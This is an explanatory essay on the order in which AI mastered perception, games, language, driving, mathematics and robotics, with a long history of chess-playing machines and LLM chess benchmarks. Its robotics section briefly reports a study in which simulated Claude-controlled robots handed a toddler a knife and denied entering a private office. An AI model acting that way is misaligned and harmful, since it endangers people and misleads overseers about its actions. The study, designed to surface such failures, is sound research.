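The models did not always agree either. Scores from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between OpenAI's and Google's was only 0.60. Google's model successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks. It rated almost every job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians ranked in the top five.

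### Photographs, Go, language and driving

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a competition in naming the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses did not include the right name for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work Moravec had dismissed at Carnegie Mellon, built the network with two other researchers. It learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs on two graphics cards designed for video games.

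This supports the data account, since nobody had put together so many labeled photographs before ImageNet. It also supports Moravec's argument about hardware. Narayanan, who is critical of Moravec, writes that the main scientific ideas existed in the 1980s but the breakthrough had to wait until researchers used graphics processors.

The result fits Minsky's and Erdil's accounts less well. People can't explain how they recognize a dog, and they differ little in how well they do it, yet machines learned to recognize dogs before they could play Go at the highest level.

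That happened in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Schaal uses the match to illustrate the paradox because Go is hard for people. But Go had been hard for machines too, and no program came close to the best players for nearly twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. So a task's place in Narayanan's table can change from one year to the next. The checking explanation fits Go best, because AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and the rules always determined who had won.

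Language came next, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The fluency of such programs surprised even people in the field. Talking is easy for nearly everybody, and Pinker had listed answering a question among the things that were hard for machines. Erdil argues that language is new in evolutionary terms, so it makes sense that chatbots came before useful household robots. The supply of text available for training seems to me a simpler explanation, and it also explains why it didn't matter that people can't state the rules of their own grammar.

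Driving took longer to automate. Waymo, then a Google project, started testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are now much safer than human drivers and that policymakers are only now starting to pay attention to them. Erdil's account would predict that driving is automated late, because it depends on seeing and most adults learn to do it reasonably well.

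Driving is also a more closed task than it looks. Roads have lanes and signs, and a car can only steer, speed up or slow down. A good driver avoids hitting anything, whereas a robot clearing a table has to handle every object on it. McCarthy had made a similar point about landing an aircraft on a runway that other people keep clear.

### Mathematics in 2026

If reasoning were easy for machines, research mathematics should have fallen early. The Logic Theorist proved elementary theorems in 1956, but the important results came much later, and then very quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists the main ones:

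- In May 2026, an OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture.
- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.
- In October, it published 706 significant results at once.
- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

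The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. If true, it puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Earlier in 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

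Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library, and several independent programs then checked the proof. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI.

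These results support the explanation based on checking more than any other. Lean lets mathematicians settle whether somebody has succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion, as chess players always could. Mathematicians have started to depend on it. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, researchers on the Navier–Stokes problem used Lean to establish who had proved something first, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

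Checking answers can't be the whole explanation. Minsky noted in 1960 that even a program that can recognize a right answer can't practically try every possible one. Programs could check proofs in logic decades ago, but they lacked a good way to choose the next step. Language models learned how to do that largely from what mathematicians had written.

Erdil also deserves credit for putting the abstract parts of mathematics at the top of his list less than two years before the Riemann proof, when Tao and the superforecasters still expected a longer wait. He thought the only obstacle was a shortage of good training data, which researchers could probably get around. But his forecast doesn't favor his explanation over the one based on checking, because research mathematics fits both. People differ enormously in it, and a computer can check the answer.

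Since 2012, machines have learned to name objects in photographs, then to play Go, then to write fluently and drive, and only then to prove theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians. This order fits poorly with ranking tasks by evolutionary age. Narayanan was right that hard reasoning had never been easy for machines.

### Whether open-ended reasoning is still unsolved

Narayanan also wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended domains, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". He said much of his work rested on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Ten months later, AI had helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

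That is superhuman by any ordinary standard, at least for the kind of reasoning that proofs require. Whether it refutes Narayanan on open-ended research depends on what counts as open. Proving a stated theorem is a closed domain, because the rules of inference are exact, the goal is fixed, and a program can check whether the proof is complete. Narayanan had suggested that a lack of ways to check results might limit reasoning, and that limit matters least in mathematics. His explanation has therefore held up better than his general skepticism.

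Other parts of mathematical research are more open-ended. Somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking and which approaches look promising, and explain the result so that others can use it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof came without an explanatory paper, and mathematicians expect to spend months working out what it contains. Because this was a collaboration, it doesn't show that AI could have replaced the mathematician.

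The proofs are weaker evidence about fields outside mathematics. A biologist may need months to find out whether a hypothesis is right, and the experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. A planner can't test seating plans by holding the same wedding many times. I think that Narayanan's claim is no longer true of proving theorems, but that these results leave it open for law, medicine and laboratory science.

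### Robots in homes and factories

People have been forecasting household robots for decades. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still think the evidence has recently become much better.

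The best results in homes come from Figure, a humanoid robot company, which tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

The robots had never been in these homes, and Figure had collected no data there. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report on the test. That is remarkable compared with the Stanford Cart, which had trouble with white cardboard, but it is still not good enough for a household. If each of the three chores had an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would finish all three on only 18% of days.

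The comparison within the test is more informative than the total. Robots with the same hardware and task data, but without training on a large collection of human behavior, succeeded in only 9% of trials. Since that training was the only difference, the result is unusually direct support for the data account. Figure is building the collection by paying people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* that the company plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year.

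Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, found something similar when it trained versions of its π0.5 model without some of the usual data:

| Training data | Success in familiar conditions | Followed instructions in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without pictures and text from the web | 82% | 80% |
| Without data from other kinds of robots | 67% | 67% |
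| Without data from stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 33% |

Removing the data from other homes hurt performance most, particularly in unfamiliar conditions. Web data made almost no difference in familiar conditions but helped when the robot faced something new.

These experiments don't refute Erdil, who expects large amounts of data to make up for worse algorithms. A toddler learns to pick up a towel without watching thousands of hours of film, so the brain evidently starts with some advantage. But the experiments do suggest that progress in robotics may depend on how fast companies can collect recordings. Robot data would take about 17 years to grow 120,000-fold if it doubled every year, and about five if it grew tenfold every year. Robots may not need as much data as language models, but nobody knows how much they do need.

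Factories are easier because the same part arrives in the same place. Sacra, an investment research firm, writes that Figure's earlier robots contributed to the production of more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars, and that 40 newer ones now work at the same plant. These counts don't show how much of the work the robots did. Experience at the plant led Figure to redesign the electronics in the forearm and wrist. A robot therefore also needs a durable body, which none of the four accounts covers.

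Companies have also begun to offer robots for homes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. Selling a service is a stronger commitment than showing a video, though customers will care how often the robot finishes the job.

General-purpose AI models have also started to control robots, which allows a closer test of the original contrast. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave the five latest publicly available Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but in the simulations they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered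 a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't show how often the failures would occur in practice. The comparison still holds the model and the situation fixed and changes only whether the model has to perceive and act. It also counts against Narayanan's suspicion that reasoning may not be separable from older skills, since these models reason well in writing but handle a simulated room badly. But they learned from text written by people who could see and move, and may have picked up some of those skills from it.

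## What success at one task has been taken to show since 1997

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, and Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves. Peterson noted in *Silicon Champions of the Game* (1997) that no computer had previously won a match against a reigning world champion. Anyone who had believed that a champion program would need general intelligence now had to conclude either that Deep Blue had it or that the belief was wrong. Most people decided the belief was wrong, as Douglas Hofstadter had a year earlier.

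### Hofstadter's change of mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that only "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, would be able to beat everyone at chess. If invited to play, such a program might reply that chess bored it and that it would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue's success, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

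Hofstadter's retraction was his often-quoted remark that he used to think chess required thought. Ensmenger presents it as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, but The Spokesman-Review quoted it in February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only the first game of an earlier match, which Kasparov went on to win. One game was enough to change Hofstadter's mind because he could see that a machine with no interest in poetry, or in anything else, was playing at the champion's level.

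Kasparov drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same game because he judged the move itself rather than, as Hofstadter did, the method behind it. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" when the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He saw no forced way to win the pawn back and would have made the move himself on instinct. But a program can give up the pawn without instinct if it searches far enough ahead to find a way to recover it.

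### McCarthy on racing fruit flies

Less than a month after the 1997 match, John McCarthy complained in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 "on breeding racing Drosophila", producing some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

McCarthy took it as a sign of how little researchers understood that a computer needed many millions of times as much computing as a person to play chess at Deep Blue's level. That figure depends on what one counts. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, about 800 million times as many as the 44 that de Groot's chess master considered. But by Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue had only about a thirtieth of the total computing power of a human brain. Both comparisons could be right if the brain spends most of its effort on something other than examining positions,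 and McCarthy wanted researchers to find out what that was.

He named three things that people do and champion programs did not:

| What people do | What happened in chess programs | Why it matters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only promising moves | Programmers dropped this because it sometimes threw out good moves | Go offers up to 361 moves in a position, against about 40 in chess |
| Reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position | An early Soviet program did this, but later ones rejected the same moves millions of times | Repeating the work is affordable only on a very fast computer |
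| Split the board into parts, analyze each, then consider how they interact | Programs treated the position as a whole | People use this method on all kinds of problems |

McCarthy illustrated the last one with a chessboard 32 squares wide. He expected that people would play almost as well on it as on a normal board, but that programs could no longer search deeply. If the wide board offered 140 moves per position instead of 35, Deep Blue's full search would reach only 8 plies instead of 12, according to the formula for perfect pruning.

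His remedy was to hold tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on a single model of computer. He was right that good play needed much less computing than Deep Blue used. GRYOnline.pl's Polish report *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena* describes how an Anthropic researcher ran a modern chess program on a computer from 1995 and beat an older program running on a modern PC. This shows how much chess software has improved, but not that the improvement came from adopting McCarthy's three methods.

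### Whether chess steered AI research

Ensmenger turned this complaint into a historical argument by comparing chess to the fruit fly. When geneticists adopted the fly, research on how parents transmit traits flourished and embryology suffered. In AI, he argues, tournaments rewarded deep search, which distracted researchers from methods that would have been more useful for other problems. Chess programs also visibly improved every year, which made them good publicity for a field that was disappointing its funders. He thinks the result was stronger chess programs but little theory.

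This describes computer chess well. For it to describe AI as a whole, Ensmenger would have to show that much of the field worked on chess, and he gives no figure for that. He counts hundreds of academic papers on chess over roughly half a century. Even 900 papers in 45 years would be only 20 a year, in a field whose main conference attracted nearly 1,000 people in 1977. Six programs entered the first US computer chess championship. The large government funding programs paid for work on translation, speech and robots.

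Ensmenger also counts thousands of chess programs, but hobbyists wrote many of them. Peter Jennings's Microchess fit in about a kilobyte of memory, and its versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. The hobbyists who improved such programs would probably not have worked on computer vision instead. Chess seems to have influenced how the public judged AI much more than what most researchers worked on.

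### AlphaZero

Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that researchers had found new uses for the fruit fly after gene mapping became routine, but that computer chess had "no such second act". Six years later Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

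AlphaZero used a neural network that took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The search spent most of its time on the moves that the network rated highly. The network then trained on the results of the games, which improved its play in the next ones. In this way AlphaZero learned to select promising moves, which Shannon had wanted programs to do in 1950 but programmers could not write reliable rules for.

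DeepMind used the same method to train programs to play Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. McCarthy was right that a Go program would need to select moves. He also called splitting the board into parts "absolutely necessary", but DeepMind's programmers never had to tell the program how to do that.

By McCarthy's standard, AlphaZero made chess a laboratory for AI research again, because its learning algorithm proved useful outside chess. DeepMind later used it in AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. Among chess engines, the free program Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero directly, but Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and took its neural network design from shogi programmers. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) therefore overstates AlphaZero's influence when it calls the program the basis of all modern chess engines.

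The training method was general within a limited range, since all three games are closed domains and DeepMind supplied the exact rules of each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the trained programs were not general. Like Deep Blue, the network trained on chess could not play Go.

### When a machine's success stops counting

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that a year earlier he had told his students to expect many more years of human superiority at chess. After Deep Blue proved him wrong, he noticed many people rushing to assure everyone that it was not actually intelligent. *How hard is chess*, an essay in Time, said that a person would need significant intelligence to beat the champion, but that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord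 proposed testing machines on their ability to create instead, for example by writing fiction. Language models now write stories on request, but few people think this has settled whether machines are intelligent.

Researchers call this habit of no longer regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it the "AI effect". There is a good case that this is unfair. If critics replace every test that a machine passes, no result could change their minds. They also tend to dismiss a machine's ability once they understand how it works, although nobody would think less of Kasparov's intelligence if neuroscientists explained his brain. Hofstadter's comparison with flying weakens his own argument, because an airplane flies without flapping its wings.

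The case on the other side is that people can discover that a test was bad. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain machine has general intelligence, and a 90% chance that a machine with general intelligence would beat the world champion. What they should conclude from a win depends mostly on how likely a machine without general intelligence is to win:

| Chance that a machine without general intelligence wins | Chance that the winner has general intelligence |
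|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 1.8% |

Hofstadter's beliefs in 1979 were close to the first row. Deep Blue did nothing except play chess, so its success was evidence for the second row. Anyone who knew this and still treated a win at chess as proof of general intelligence would have been mistaken.

These arguments answer different questions. Deep Blue chose excellent moves in positions that nobody had prepared it for, and it seems stubborn to deny that this is a narrow kind of intelligence. But its skill at chess gave no reason to expect competence at anything else. Changing the test for general intelligence was therefore reasonable, as long as people admitted that their old test had failed, as Hofstadter and McDermott did.

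### Language models at chess

Language models reversed Hofstadter's prediction. By 2023 they could talk about poetry, but most of them could hardly get through a game of chess.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had more than 50 models play against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Before each move, a model could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid answer, or if it used up ten turns of conversation without moving. Each model played 30 games, with these average results:

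| Type of model | Won | Drew | Checkmated by the random player | Lost by failing to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without special training in reasoning | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |
| With special training in reasoning | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0% | 24.4% |

Shannon usually needed four or five moves to beat a random player. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, was the only model that won every game against such a player, and it took about 20 moves. At its low setting, o3 reached a rating of about 758 against a chess engine with adjustable strength, slightly above the average player on Chess.com. GPT-4o rarely broke the rules but drew 90% of its games because it could not checkmate the random player.

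The newest ratings come from ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent project that includes models released in November 2026. Each model gets the position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. If it makes an illegal move, it may try once more, and a second illegal move loses the game. The rating scale matches the one on the chess website Lichess, except that it has no minimum. A random player is rated 400.

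| Model | Released | Rating (95% interval) | Games | Moves legal on first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nov. 2022 | −500 (−588 to −412) | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 (−82 to 95) | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sept. 2023 | 1643 (1545 to 1741) | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | Nov. 2025 | 1430 (1277 to 1582) | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | April 2026 | 378 (258 to 498) | 38 | 97.2% |
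| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Sept. 2026 | 1996 (1895 to 2096) | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | Nov. 2026 | 1867 (1637 to 2098) | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Nov. 2026 | 2243 (2038 to 2449) | 13 | 99.8% |

If errors were independent, GPT-4 would get through 40 moves without attempting an illegal one in about one game in 275, and Gemini 4 Carbon would do so in 92% of games. Bernstein's 1957 program did not attempt illegal moves, because it chose from moves that its own routines had found to be legal.

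The best models have become much better at chess. ChessBenchLLM estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon would have an international rating of about 2130. That is about the level Northwestern's program had reached by the late 1970s, though ratings from different periods are only roughly comparable. The estimate is also based on only thirteen games, and the project's developer expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting their weaknesses.

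Models have also caught up with good human players at choosing single moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with one best move. No leading model reached 40% when the research group published it in December 2025. The best score has since risen to 83%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, so the model's lead may not be real.

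### What a chess rating says about a broad system

Chess ratings have mostly risen over several years as models became more capable overall, as they should if chess were a good measure of generality, but there are large exceptions. GPT-5.5 played about as well as a random player, a thousand points below GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, played better than either of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and an Anthropic model from the same month have the same score on Epoch AI's overall index, but Gemini solved 51% of the chess puzzles and the Anthropic model solved 21%.

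A system's high chess rating can also come from a component that only plays chess. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton University released Queen, a language model that plays at about 2697 Elo. It contains a network taken from Leela Chess Zero and puts that network's evaluations into words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that Queen lost all 32 of its games without the network.

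Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* nevertheless argued in August 2025 that games give "a robust signal" of general problem-solving intelligence. Google conceded that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model, but pointed out that the language models weren't built for a particular game. This argument is better than the one from the 1950s, because a model that has never specialized in chess must use abilities it also uses for other things, such as keeping track of a changing situation. But the argument depends on how the model was trained, and outsiders usually don't know how much chess its developers included.

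Most of these tests also forbid tools, which a generally intelligent player might well use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a different set of games, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own board readers, search algorithms and planners when it had the chance. Such a model could presumably write a program that plays chess better than it does.

### How researchers guard against overreading a benchmark

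One precaution is to use problems that no model can have seen. Epoch AI starts each game with six random moves by each side, lets Stockfish continue at varying strength, and looks for positions where the player missed the only good move. Other researchers test what a model has understood. *ChessArena* (2025) includes questions that ask for all legal moves of a piece that has none. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used 500 impossible positions, some with two white kings, and counted any numerical evaluation as a failure.

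*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts an answer with no readable move as an illegal move. Kolasani and colleagues let models ask for a list of legal moves, while ChessBenchLLM's models have to work them out. Illegal-move rates from these tests are therefore not comparable.

Outside reviewers can catch failures unrelated to chess. In October 2026 the auditing organization Generality Labs found that several versions of Claude had often used up their text allowance on Epoch's puzzles without submitting a move. Epoch changed the procedure and reran the models. Epoch also reviews other groups' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight newly reviewed benchmarks, one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

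Researchers also combine tests. Google added poker and the party game Werewolf to its chess competition because, as *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains, chess is a game of perfect information and "the real world is not". Epoch's index pools 59 benchmarks, including the chess puzzles. An average can hide differences, so Epoch also publishes scores by subject. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest overall score at the time but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

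When ARC Prize, an organization that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks, launched its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of general intelligence. The benchmark puts a model into new games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning between moves and 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes. It needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on that measure. The organization called this a major milestone but repeated its caveat about general intelligence; the games still have fixed rules and definite goals.

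The most direct way to check whether models can do a job is to give them tasks from it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.
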